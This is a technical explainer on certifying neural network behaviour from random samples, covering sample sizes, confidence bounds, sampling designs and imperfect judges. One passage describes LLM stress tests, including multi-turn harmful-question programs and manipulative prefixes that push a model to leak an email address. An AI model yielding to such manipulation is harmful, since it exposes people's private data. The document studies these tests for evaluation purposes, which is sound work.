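# Certifying a Learned Model's Behaviour from Random Samples: Sample Sizes, Guarantees and Limits

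## What a sampling-based certificate claims

A sampling-based certificate is an upper bound on how often a learned model, such as a neural network, breaks a stated requirement. To get one, a tester draws inputs at random, runs the model on each and checks every output. The tester then uses a theorem to convert the results into a bound on the failure rate over all inputs the same random source could produce, including untested ones. These theorems come from statistics, learning theory and control engineering, and they rely only on the model's inputs and outputs.

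Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph correctly. A tester makes 1,375 copies of the photograph, adding random noise to each, such as independent Gaussian noise on every pixel. If the classifier labels every copy correctly, the tester may conclude that this kind of noise changes the label with probability at most 0.01. If the true probability were higher, the chance of all 1,375 copies being labelled correctly would be less than one in a million (0.99 to the power 1,375 is just under 10⁻⁶). Anderson and Sojoudi (2020) study nearly this case on classifiers of handwritten digits in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*. Their formula is looser, so it would require 2,964 copies, and it handles one wrong label at a time.

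Testing one photograph gives no information about a second one, or about blur, rotation or stronger noise on the first. Nor does a clean record show that no failing copy exists. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) checked 500 requirements on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Violations were known to exist for 172 of the requirements, but plain random sampling with ten billion draws found none for 8 of those 172. From such a record, a tester could certify a failure rate below about 1.4 in a billion, at the same one-in-a-million risk, even though a failing input exists.

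The rest of the subject needs a handful of terms.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling distribution | The distribution from which the tester independently draws the N test inputs | The photograph plus Gaussian noise |
| Violation set | The inputs on which the model breaks the stated property | The noisy copies that get a wrong label |
| Violation probability | The probability that an input from a named distribution falls in the violation set | Unknown |
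| Tolerance (ε) | The largest violation probability that the certificate permits | 0.01 |
| Confidence parameter (δ) | The probability, over the draw of the sample, that the tester issues the certificate although its bound is false | 10⁻⁶ |

Notation varies between papers. Some use α instead of δ, and *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) uses δ for the tolerated failure probability and ε for the range of inputs under test.

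### Two layers of probability

The tolerance ε and the confidence parameter δ refer to the probabilities of different events. The tolerance ε is the largest acceptable probability, here one in a hundred, that a new noisy copy made by the same procedure gets a wrong label. The confidence parameter δ limits the probability that the tester draws 1,375 copies that lead to certifying a model whose error rate is above ε.

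The violation probability itself, v for short, is a fixed number that nobody knows. If v is 0.02, each copy passes with probability 0.98, and all 1,375 pass with a probability of about 10⁻¹². If v is only just above 0.01, all of them pass about once in a million tests. So whenever the bound is false, a clean record is at least that improbable, and the guarantee amounts to no more than this:

if v > ε, then Pr(the tester issues the certificate) ≤ δ.

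The probability that a certified model is unsafe can differ greatly from δ, because it depends on what people submit for testing. Suppose δ is 10⁻⁶ and a laboratory submits a million pairs of classifier and photograph, each with v just above 0.01. On average about one pair passes by luck, and any certificate issued is false. If every pair had v = 0 instead, every certificate would be true. Calculating the probability that a particular model is unsafe requires starting from a prior probability and applying Bayes' rule.

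Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, correctly explain that the region they compute may fail, with probability at most δ, to contain the promised share of a network's outputs. But they slip in their worked example, where they write that a certain safety level of the network is at least 42 "with probability at least 0.99999". The safety level is fixed for that network under that noise, so the 0.99999 applies to the sampling procedure that produced the figure 42.

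δ does not bound the opposite mistake either. A classifier with v = 0.001, ten times better than the tolerance requires, gets through 1,375 copies without a failure only about a quarter of the time. Statisticians call a false certificate a type-1 error and the refusal of a deserved one a type-2 error; *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the trade-off between the two error rates and the number of samples. One failure in 1,375 therefore costs the tester this particular certificate without showing that v exceeds 0.01.

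### What the guarantee rests on

The draws have to be independent and come from one distribution. Suppose a software fault makes the tester reuse 25 noise patterns 55 times each. The log still contains 1,375 clean results, but the tester has made only 25 draws, which support a bound of about 0.43 at the same δ.

The tester must also fix the model and the property before drawing the samples. A tester who sees two failures and then rewords the property to exclude them has no certificate, and neither does a developer who retrains the network on the failures and scores it again on the same samples. Repeated testing is a milder form of this problem. Anderson and Sojoudi search for the largest noise radius at which they can certify digit classifiers. They test one radius, enlarge or shrink it according to the result, and draw fresh samples each time. They attach a single δ of 10⁻⁵ to the final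 radius. Each step adds another chance of passing by luck, so it is safer to add up the δ of all the steps, which gives 2 × 10⁻⁴ for twenty steps. This correction requires few extra samples, because the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

Finally, a person or program must judge each output correctly. This is trivial for the noisy photograph, since the tester knows the right label, but much harder if the judge is itself a learned model. If the judge misses half of all failures at random, the certificate bounds only the probability of the failures the judge catches, and the true violation probability may be 0.02 when the certified bound is 0.01.

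The theorem makes no assumption about the size or architecture of the network. The same 1,375 copies suffice for a network with two layers or two hundred, though a deeper network takes longer to run on each copy. The noise doesn't have to be Gaussian either. Learning theorists call such results distribution-free. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) explains the term for the case of learning, where the guarantee holds for any distribution, provided that the training and test data come independently from the same one. That condition matters as much here, so if the camera changes, the old certificate no longer covers the new photographs.

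The tester does not need the model's weights either, which makes the method attractive to outside auditors. Levy and Perl propose that a regulator set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs, and that the system then have to pass a statistical test that only queries it. They recommend a tool called RoMA, which records the highest score the classifier gives to any wrong label for each sampled input, and assumes that these scores are normally distributed, if necessary after a transformation. A plain count of passes and failures does not need this assumption, but the assumption lets the tester extrapolate to failures rarer than any in the sample. If the scores are not close to normal, the extrapolation can be badly wrong, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the assumption does not always hold.

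### Every perturbation, most perturbations, or another model

The phrase "certified robust" covers claims of very different strength. The strongest claim is about the whole perturbation set, which is all the allowed altered versions of an input, such as every image within distance ρ of the original. Formal verification tries to prove that the model handles every member of this set correctly, and a successful proof involves no ε or δ. The leading tools compute upper and lower bounds on what each part of the network can output, and split the problem into smaller cases until they reach a proof or a counterexample.

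Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still describe neural network verification as an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. They report a trial in which the competition's winning tool worked on 60,000 tasks for six convolutional networks that classify small images. It left 2,994 tasks undecided after 1,000 seconds each, including 14 per cent of those for the hardest network. That is a respectable record, and the competition also set tasks on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, so Levy and Perl's ceiling of a few thousand neurons for exact methods looks too low. But proofs depend on the software that produces them, and eight of the thirteen competing tools returned at least one incorrect result or left out a required counterexample. Many tools also analyse a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, whereas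 a sampling test at least runs it with the rounded numbers it uses in practice.

A sampling-based certificate claims that a property holds for all but a fraction ε of perturbations, rather than for every one. The fraction is measured under a perturbation distribution, which is a probability distribution over altered inputs. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, defend this weaker claim by arguing that real inputs come from sources with no hostile intent and that practical networks are unlikely to meet the worst-case standard. Webb and colleagues add that most applications can tolerate some risk. When a counterexample exists, a verifier reports only that the property fails, whereas a violation probability shows how common failures are.

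I find nothing to object to in that argument as long as chance selects the perturbation.

Webb and colleagues concede that a sampling-based certificate gives less assurance against a deliberate attacker, who will search for failing inputs and needs only one. Even a violation probability of exactly 0 is not a formal proof that no input fails, because the failing inputs may form a set that random draws hit with probability zero.

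Randomised smoothing yields a guarantee against every perturbation within a radius, but the guarantee applies to a new, smoothed classifier built from the base classifier. As *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) describes it, the smoothed classifier gives an image the label that the base classifier gives most often to noisy copies of that image. If one label wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem shows that no perturbation within a certain radius can change the smoothed classifier's answer. The margin can rarely be computed exactly, so it is estimated by sampling. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) uses one batch of noisy copies to guess the winning label and a second to bound how often it wins, so the label is fixed before the samples that test it are drawn. The guarantee for that radius then holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the sampling. A company that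 certifies the smoothed classifier but ships the base classifier has no guarantee for what it ships. More noise makes the smoothed classifier more robust but less accurate.

### Where the method comes from

The mathematics behind these certificates is decades old. Around 1970, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out the conditions under which the frequencies in a sample are close to the true probabilities for every event in a family at once. In 1984, Leslie Valiant defined "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which requires a learner to find, with high probability, a rule with a small error rate. "Approximately" corresponds to ε and "probably" to δ.

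In the 1990s, control engineers including Roberto Tempo and Mathukumalli Vidyasagar began using random sampling to check controllers that had uncertain physical parameters and were too hard to analyse exactly. In 2005 and 2006, Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi published theory for the scenario approach, which fits a design to randomly sampled constraints and bounds the probability that the design violates a new constraint.

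Applications to neural networks became more common from about 2019, after the work of Webb and colleagues and of Mangal and colleagues. Anderson and Sojoudi used the scenario approach to certify noise radii on digit classifiers about 7 to 44 times as large as those of PROVEN, an earlier method that bounds the failure probability analytically. The comparison favours sampling a little, because PROVEN's bounds can't be wrong because of an unlucky sample. More recent work combines sampling with formal verification. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits a network's behaviour into cases, as a formal verifier would, and estimates their probabilities by sampling, with confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁴ on nearly all its test problems. For systems that evolve over time, such as vehicles and robots, Samari, Abate and colleagues count a few hundred articles on guarantees from data in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex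 Dynamical Systems* (2026). They separate the statistical guarantees, which come from PAC learning and the scenario approach, from those that rely on a known limit to how fast the system's behaviour can change, or on other known structure.

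## Stating the property and the distribution to sample from

A tester states the property as a rule that marks each draw as a pass or a failure, and the sampling distribution as a procedure that produces the draws. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) expresses the rule as a function that takes one input and the network and returns 0 or 1. If 1 stands for a failure, the violation probability is the average of that function over the sampling distribution. The paper's tool, PROVERO, also works on randomised networks that keep no state between runs.

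### From "robust" to pass or fail

For an image classifier, the rule compares the model's label for the noisy copy with either its label for the original image or the true label, and the tester has to choose which. If a classifier reads a handwritten 7 as a 1 and still does so under noise, it passes the rule that the label must not change but fails the rule that the label must be right.

This choice can matter more than the noise. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network labels 87.72 per cent of the clean test images correctly, and the researchers drop the rest before adding noise. It labels 97.21 per cent of the noisy copies of the remaining images correctly, so the violation probability is about 0.03. Over all the images, it would be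 nearer 0.15, unless noise often corrects the network's mistakes.

An object detector returns a list of boxes, so "still detects the pedestrian" needs a more detailed definition. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) counts a draw as a pass if at least one box in the final output has the right class and overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The paper applies this rule after the step that removes duplicate boxes. Earlier verifiers ignored that step, even though it can remove the only good box.

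For a network that outputs numbers, such as a controller, the rule is usually a set of inequalities. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) require several weighted sums of the outputs to stay above given limits, and a draw passes only if all of them do. Treating the inequalities as one event requires only one claim with one δ. Their method computes the final bound without relying on a random sample. It cuts the input space into boxes, proves some entirely safe and others entirely unsafe, and adds up the boxes' probabilities under Gaussian noise. This gives a guaranteed range for the probability of passing, with no δ, but their test cases include controllers with only a handful of inputs, such as an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

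### What an imperfect judge adds

When the output is free text, the rule is usually "the judge accepts the answer", and the judge is often another language model. Suppose the judge flags a share t of the failing answers and a share f of the acceptable ones. If the true violation probability is v, the judge flags answers at the rate

f + (t − f) × v.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of right ones. Its raw score overstates the accuracy of any model whose true accuracy is below 75 per cent and understates it for any model above that. Models up for certification are mostly far above 75 per cent, so most of the answers the judge flags would be false alarms. For a model with v = 0.01, the judge would flag 10.6 per cent of answers.

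Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build a test on this formula. The tester first estimates t and f on a smaller set of answers that people have also labelled, then compares the flagged rate with f + (t − f)ε to certify that v is below ε. A safety margin covers the errors in those estimates, but it uses a normal approximation, which is poor when the labelled set contains few failures. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, 100 labelled answers contain about one failure, which is too few to estimate t.

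For a strict tolerance, the judge may save no human labour. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05, t = 0.9 and f = 0.02, the judge flags 2 per cent of a flawless model's answers and 2.88 per cent of the answers from a model at the limit. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, people would have to label about 680 acceptable answers to separate the two, and a flawless model would still pass only half the time, however many answers the judge scored. Without the judge, people need to label only 299 answers, and a flawless model always passes. The judge is more useful at looser tolerances, such as the 0.25 in Feng and colleagues' main illustration.

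If false alarms are rare, the tester can use a simpler correction. The flagged rate is at least t × v, so dividing its upper bound by a lower bound on t gives a valid upper bound on v. For example, if the flagged rate is at most 0.01 and t is at least 0.8, then v is at most 0.01 / 0.8 = 0.0125. The δ for this bound on v is the sum of the δs for the other two bounds.

The human-labelled answers used to estimate t and f should come from the model under test. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the mix of answers changes, if the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is right. But Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that these rates can also depend heavily on which model wrote the answer. He scores a judge by the share of right answers it accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1, so a score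 of 0 means the verdicts carry no information. On biology questions, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 as a judge of Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 as a judge of Gemma 3 12B. In one of his comparisons, sharing one calibration between two models led to a confident ranking in the wrong order.

### Four sampling designs

Once the rule is fixed, the tester decides what counts as one draw. Each choice supports a different claim.

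| Design | One draw | Claim, at confidence 1 − δ |
|---|---|---|
| (a) One input, many perturbations | A random perturbation of a fixed input | A new random perturbation of this input causes a failure with probability at most ε |
| (b) Fresh inputs, one perturbation each | A new input and one random perturbation of it | A new input, randomly perturbed, fails with probability at most ε |
| (c) Fresh inputs with an oracle | A new input and the oracle's verdict on it | At most a fraction ε of new inputs have any failing perturbation in the perturbation set |
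| (d) Programmed prompts | A prompt that a program assembles at random, and the model's answer | A new prompt from the same program gets a failing answer with probability at most ε |

The noisy photograph and the detector test, which perturbs one image, are both cases of design (a). Liu and colleagues define their guarantee for inputs drawn from "a distribution" over the allowed perturbations, but they don't specify which one in the definition. The certified fraction has no definite meaning until the distribution is specified. Baluta and colleagues point out that the fraction of failing perturbations can rank two networks differently from the distance to the nearest failure. For example, a network with a few failures close to the photograph may have a smaller failing fraction than one with many failures slightly further out and none nearby.

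Design (c) needs a local robustness oracle, a procedure that returns how far one input can move before the output changes. If the oracle is a sound verifier, a result of "robust" is proven, but a result of "not robust" from an incomplete verifier may only mean that the proof attempt failed. Counting every undecided input as a failure keeps the certificate valid but can make it useless. For example, 14 per cent of tasks were left undecided for the hardest network in Ladner and colleagues' trial, and counting them as failures would rule out any tolerance much below 0.14.

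An attack algorithm used as the oracle errs in the other direction. It may find no failing perturbation for an input that has one, so the certificate bounds only the share of inputs that this attack can break.

A small ε under design (c) implies an equally small one under design (b), as long as the random noise stays inside the perturbation set. But ε can be large under (c) even when it is small under (b). Wang and colleagues obtained the 97.21 per cent for ResNet18 with uniform noise of at most 16/255 of the brightness range per pixel. Within the same limit, AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, made the model misclassify every image.

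### A hundred images are a hundred draws

The most common mistake is to run design (a) on many images and report the result as design (b). For example, a tester takes 100 random images, perturbs each 1,000 times, sees no failure and reports 100,000 clean tests. These tests are not independent draws, because they come from only 100 images. They therefore do not support the bound that 100,000 independent draws would give, which is a violation probability of at most 0.00003 with 95 per cent confidence.

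Suppose 3 per cent of images are fragile and fail on half their perturbations, while the rest never fail. The violation probability is then 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015, which is 500 times the reported bound. A fragile image is practically certain to fail at least once in 1,000 tries, so the test finds no failures only if none of the 100 images is fragile. The probability of this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If all 100,000 image-perturbation pairs were drawn independently, the probability of finding no failures would be about 10⁻⁶⁵⁶.

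A 95 per cent guarantee allows a 5 per cent risk, so this population alone does not show that the tester's guarantee fails. If the fragile share is 1 per cent instead, the violation probability is 0.005, still far above the reported bound of 0.00003, but the tester finds no violations 37 per cent of the time, well over the 5 per cent that the guarantee allows. Extra perturbations make the problem worse, because a million per image would shrink the reported bound a thousandfold and leave the 37 per cent unchanged.

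The correct analysis gives each image one score, the share of its perturbations that failed. The 100 scores are independent, each with expected value v. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, each is above zero with probability at least v, so all 100 are zero with probability at most (1 − v)¹⁰⁰. This falls below 5 per cent once v exceeds 0.0295. Observing no failures therefore supports an upper bound on v of about 0.03, a thousand times weaker than the naive bound.

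The extra 999 perturbations per image make fragile images easier to detect. With one perturbation per image, the population with 3 per cent fragile images would produce a clean record 22 per cent of the time rather than 5. An image that fails on more than 1 per cent of its perturbations would almost certainly show a failure in 1,000 tries, so after a clean record the tester may also conclude that at most about 3 per cent of images are that fragile.

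When the record contains failures, the tester can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement, a method called the bootstrap. Fiedler advises resampling the unit that matches the evaluation design, which here is a whole image with all its perturbations. If the record contains no failures, every resample also has none, so the bootstrap gives no usable bound. Published error bars often omit the uncertainty that comes from the choice of images. Wang and colleagues report 97.21 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points over ten runs, but repeated runs on one test set measure only the noise from the perturbations. With about 8,800 images, the choice of images could contribute a standard deviation of up to 0.18 points.

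### Prompts from a program

A language model has no obvious equivalent of a ball around a photograph, so the tester has to build the distribution. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) designed *Lumos*, a small programming language for this. A Lumos program opens with the command `estimateProb`, followed by δ, the number of draws and the method for computing the bound, such as a Clopper–Pearson interval. The next lines assemble one random prompt and collect the model's answer, and the closing command, `toEstimate`, records a pass or a failure. Lumos reruns these lines from the same starting state for every draw.

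One program tests conversations. The programmer supplies a graph of harmful questions, with links between questions of similar meaning. The program picks a question at random, follows a link to a second and then another to a third, and puts all three to the model in one conversation. The draw passes only if the judge finds all three answers safe. The answers within a conversation depend on one another, but this doesn't invalidate the guarantee because the whole conversation counts as one draw.

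For draws to be independent, the outside tools, including the judge, must keep no memory from one run to the next, and their behaviour must not change during the test. The second condition fails if a vendor updates the judge halfway through.

Even a sound interval can describe the wrong property. Chaudhary and colleagues showed simulated driving scenes to Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, and asked whether a right turn was possible. From 200 draws per condition, they certified that the probability of a correct answer was between 0.78 and 0.88 in clear weather and between 0.03 and 0.10 in heavy rain. The road is clear in every scene, so the right answer is always "yes", and a model that answered "yes" to everything would score perfectly. The model's mistake is therefore refusing a turn it could safely make, although they call the heavy-rain result a critical safety failure.

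Their privacy test shows that the distribution also includes how a model picks its words. The test puts random manipulative text before a request for someone's email address. For Qwen-3 (4B), the interval for the probability of keeping the address private was 0.94 to 0.99 when they sampled one answer per prompt, but the bounds averaged 0.52 to 0.76 when a verifier covered everything the model might generate. They conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the model has at least a 24 per cent chance of leaking an address. That figure averages ten claims of type (a), each about one fixed request with 50 random prefixes. The ten δs of 0.05 add up to 0.5, so simple addition guarantees the average with only 50 per cent confidence. The requests were also the first ten in a dataset, not a random draw, so the figure does not extend to other requests.

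### Who can defend the distribution

Testers mostly use uniform or Gaussian noise because it is easy to draw. Wang and colleagues call these choices "merely illustrative" and note that the assessor is supposed to justify a distribution for each application, often without the evidence to do so. An engineer who has measured a camera's noise can justify a distribution, but it may be very different from uniform or Gaussian noise, since sensor noise can grow in dark regions and motion blur depends on speed. Distributions over rotations and brightness changes are also fairly easy to justify, because their limits are physical quantities that an installer can check.

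The distribution is harder to state for paraphrases. The tester usually gets them from another language model, so the distribution is whatever that model writes under its current settings. The tester would need logs of real requests to check whether users write like that.

A uniform distribution can be a poor choice, even though it seems neutral. In a ball around an image made of 3,072 numbers, all but about 4 parts in 10¹⁴ of the volume lies in the outermost 1 per cent of the radius, so uniform draws almost never test a small perturbation. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a related problem for agents with memory. Uniform draws over the memory's possible states include many that no sequence of events could produce. They train a classifier to recognise the states that arise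 when the agent runs and count violations only among the states it recognises, so the resulting claim also depends on the classifier's accuracy.

A developer can raise a model's pass rate by choosing a favourable noise distribution. Wang and colleagues found that shrinking the noise limit from 16/255 to 4/255 raised ResNet18's pass rate from 97.26 to 99.71 per cent. The shape of the noise matters more. When they searched for an unfavourable distribution within the 16/255 limit, they found one with a pass rate of 76.29 per cent. Their search generates noise at low resolution and enlarges it, so neighbouring pixels change together. This is probably part of the reason it lowers the pass rate more than independent noise does.

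They propose reporting the lowest pass rate over a whole set of distributions, which means that someone must still choose the set. If the set has no restrictions, the worst distribution puts all its weight on a failing perturbation, and the claim becomes one about every perturbation. Their search also did not reliably find the minimum. Distributions that may depend on the image include those that ignore it, so allowing this dependence cannot raise the lowest pass rate. Yet the search ended at 84.17 per cent when the distribution could depend on the image and at 73.25 per cent when it could not, so it must have missed worse distributions in the first case.

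With prompts and simulated scenes, the easiest way to hide a failure is to dilute it with easy cases. In another of the driving tests, the question is whether the car must stop, and the program decides at random whether a barrier blocks the road. If the programmer leaves the road empty in 19 scenes out of 20, a model that never brakes fails only 5 per cent of the time. A separate certificate for the barrier scenes would expose the failure. Lumos makes dilution easier to catch because an auditor can read the sampling weights in the program. Levy and Perl want a regulator to set the range of inputs, but the regulator would have to set the distribution as well, because ResNet18's pass rate within the single range of 16/255 can be anything from 97 per cent down to zero, depending on the distribution.

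## How many samples one fixed claim needs

Once the model, the rule and the sampling distribution are fixed, the tester still has to choose the number of draws, N. The cheapest test accepts no failures at all. If v is above ε, N independent draws all pass with probability less than (1 − ε)^N. To keep the risk of a false certificate at or below δ, the tester needs

(1 − ε)^N ≤ δ, which means N ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − ε).

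For ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this gives the 1,375 noisy copies of the photograph. Because −ln(1 − ε) is slightly larger than ε, the simpler N = ln(1/δ)/ε is always enough, and here it gives 1,382. With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so N draws with no failures give an upper bound of about 3/N on the failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises N only from 299 to 1,375, but lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies N by about ten.

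### When some of the draws fail

The Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, covers any number of failures. After k failures in N draws, the upper bound on v is the number u that solves

Σ C(N, i) uⁱ (1 − u)^(N−i) = δ, summing over i from 0 to k.

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the violation probability is u. When k = 0, it is (1 − u)^N, the zero-failure formula. The bound is false only when the number of failures is so low that, under the true violation probability v, the probability of seeing that many or fewer is below δ. This happens with probability at most δ.

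Three failures in 1,000 draws give an observed rate of 0.003 and a 95 per cent upper bound of about 0.0077. Thirty failures in 10,000 give the same observed rate but a bound of about 0.0041. Software often reports a two-sided interval, which splits δ between its ends. For three failures in 1,000, the upper end of that interval is 0.0087. A certificate needs only the upper end, so the tester can assign all of δ to it.

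If N was fixed in advance, the bound is valid however many failures occur. One failure among the 1,375 noisy copies still supports a bound of 0.0121 at δ = 10⁻⁶, slightly above the planned 0.01. A larger sample makes narrow misses like this rarer. With about 2,530 draws, the tester can accept up to five failures and still certify 0.01. A classifier with v = 0.001 passes that test about 96 per cent of the time, compared with a quarter of the time for the zero-failure test.

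A sample can also be so small that no result could lead to certification. Andrew (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs*, studied systems that read a synthetic clinical note and decide whether a diagnosis came before, during or after the start of treatment. Andrew made 100 variants of each note, each with one or two small edits, such as a synonym or a simulated scanning error. A note could be certified only if the lower bounds on the probability of an unchanged answer and the probability of unchanged evidence both reached 1 − α.

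In the run on BioClinicalBERT, a language model trained on medical text, α was 0.01, split equally between the two bounds. Even 100 successes out of 100 give a lower bound of only 0.005^(1/100), or 0.948, so no note could have reached the required 0.99. Passing would have required 528 clean variants. Andrew reports the problem and warns against reading the resulting certification rate of zero as an estimate of robustness. In a separate run on a larger language model, α was 0.05, so 72 clean variants were enough, and the basic version of that system was certified on 5 of 20 notes. Because α sets both the tolerance and the confidence, changing it from 0.05 to 0.01 multiplies the required sample by about seven. Computing the bound for a perfect score before running such a test would reveal the problem.

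### Certifying a limit or estimating a rate

Sometimes the tester wants to know the rate itself. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits the chance that the observed rate is off by t or more, in either direction, to 2e^(−2Nt²). Setting this equal to δ gives

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

| Goal, with δ = 10⁻⁶ | ε or t = 0.01 | ε or t = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Certify v ≤ ε, no failures allowed | 1,375 | 13,809 |
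| Certify v ≤ ε, one failure allowed | 1,661 | 16,681 |
| Estimate v to within t either way | 72,544 | 7,254,329 |

From one column to the next, the certificates need about ten times as many samples and the estimate needs a hundred times as many. The difference comes from the standard deviation of the observed rate, √(v(1 − v)/N). If v is near one half, this is about 1/(2√N), so making the error ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many samples. If v is near a small ε, it is about √(ε/N). To tell a rate of ε from a rate near zero, the tester needs a standard deviation somewhat smaller than ε, so N only has to grow in proportion to 1/ε.

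Hoeffding's formula does not contain v, so the sample size it gives has to be large enough for the worst case, v = ½. In that case about 60,000 draws are needed, so the formula's 72,544 is not much too large. For a model that rarely fails, it is far more than needed. If v is 0.01, 72,544 draws estimate v to within about 0.002. Hoeffding's inequality is even more wasteful when used for a certificate. After 1,375 draws with no failures, its one-sided version gives an upper bound of 0.071, seven times the exact one. However, it works for any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of an image's perturbations that fail, whereas the Clopper–Pearson bound is designed for passes and failures.

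### Letting the sample set the threshold

When a network outputs a number, the tester may want to find a limit that the output rarely exceeds, rather than test one chosen in advance. The simplest choice is the largest output in the sample. Let q be the value that the output exceeds with probability 0.01. The sample maximum lies below q only if all N outputs do, which has probability 0.99^N. This is the zero-failure formula again, so 299 draws give 95 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of future outputs will stay below the maximum. Samuel Wilks worked out such tolerance limits in 1941, and they hold for any distribution.

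For a two-sided range, from the smallest output to the largest, the tester needs 473 draws. Sorting the draws divides the total probability into N + 1 gaps, and the combined probability of any two gaps has the same distribution. The probability outside the range therefore has the same distribution as the probability above the second-largest output. The second-largest output lies below q only if at most one draw exceeds q, so 473 is also the sample size for a pass-or-fail test that allows one failure at the same ε and δ. In general, the tester may discard the k largest outputs and use the next one as the limit, provided that k or fewer failures in N draws would have probability at most δ if v were ε. These results cover a single threshold on a score fixed in advance. A tester who fits several parameters to the sample needs the larger samples of the scenario approach.

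*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of setting the radius of a circle so that it contains a small network's output with probability 0.999. The first estimates the whole distribution of the output's distance from the centre, using the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. This inequality leads to the same sample size as Hoeffding's but covers every possible radius at once. For an error of 0.001 at δ = 0.001, it takes 3,800,452 samples. The second method uses the largest sampled distance as the radius and needs 12,510 samples by the paper's formula. The direct calculation, ln(1,000) / −ln(0.999), gives 6,905.

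Starting from a radius of 20,000, the first method, which used the larger sample, shrank the circle to about 767, while the second shrank it only to about 16,221. The second method uses the sample maximum, which was very large because the network's inputs came from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces enormous values. But the smaller circle has a weaker guarantee than the paper claims. Its radius is the distance that 99.9 per cent of the samples stay within, with no allowance for the estimate's possible error of 0.001, so the inequality guarantees only 99.8 per cent. Discarding the 3,600 largest of the 3.8 million distances and using the next one as the radius would guarantee the full 99.9 per cent at the same δ.

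### The average guarantee of conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction also sets a threshold by sorting scores, and it appears to need fewer scores. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe its use for robots and vehicles in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*. The score might be the error of a program that predicts a pedestrian's path. The tester computes the score on K fresh calibration draws and takes the p-th smallest as the threshold, where p is (K + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up (they write δ for ε). A new score is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places in the order, so it stays within the threshold with probability at least p/(K + 1), which is at least 1 − ε.

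For ε = 0.01, 99 calibration draws are enough, and the limit is their maximum. Wilks's method needs 299 draws to use the maximum as a 99 per cent limit, because its guarantee is stronger. The conformal probability is an average over both the calibration sample and the new draw, so some calibration samples can give limits that are too low while others give limits that are higher than necessary. With 99 draws, the limit covers less than 99 per cent of new scores for 0.99⁹⁹, or 37 per cent, of calibration samples.

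More data reduces the size of the shortfall but not how often it occurs. With 999 draws, the conformal rule sets the limit at the tenth-largest score, and about 46 per cent of calibration samples give a limit that covers less than 99 per cent. The tester can be 95 per cent confident that this limit covers at least 98.4 per cent, compared with 97.0 per cent for the limit from 99 draws. To be 95 per cent confident of covering the full 99 per cent, the tester should use the fifth-largest of the 999 scores.

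Lindemann and colleagues note that conformal methods can also provide this second kind of guarantee, which is conditional on the calibration sample. The average guarantee is reasonable for an operator who recalibrates daily and cares about the failure rate over years. An auditor who approves one model with one threshold needs the conditional guarantee, because everyone who uses that model depends on the same calibration sample.

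### Stopping when the result looks good

All these sample sizes assume that the tester chose N before seeing any results. Suppose a tester with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 makes 299 draws, finds one failure and continues to 473, where the table for a fixed sample allows one failure. Either test alone would pass a model with v just above 0.01 about 5 per cent of the time, but using both gives the model two chances to pass. It has a 4.95 per cent chance of passing at 299 and a 2.60 per cent chance of failing once by then but passing at 473, so the total risk is 7.6 per cent. Two further attempts, at 628 draws with two failures allowed and at 773 with three, raise the risk to 10.7 per cent. If v is exactly 0.01, a tester who keeps drawing is certain to reach a point where the 95 per cent bound is below 0.01 and therefore false.

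Stopping early because the results look bad does not cause this problem. A tester who needs 299 draws without a failure can stop at the first failure, because stopping there never produces a certificate.

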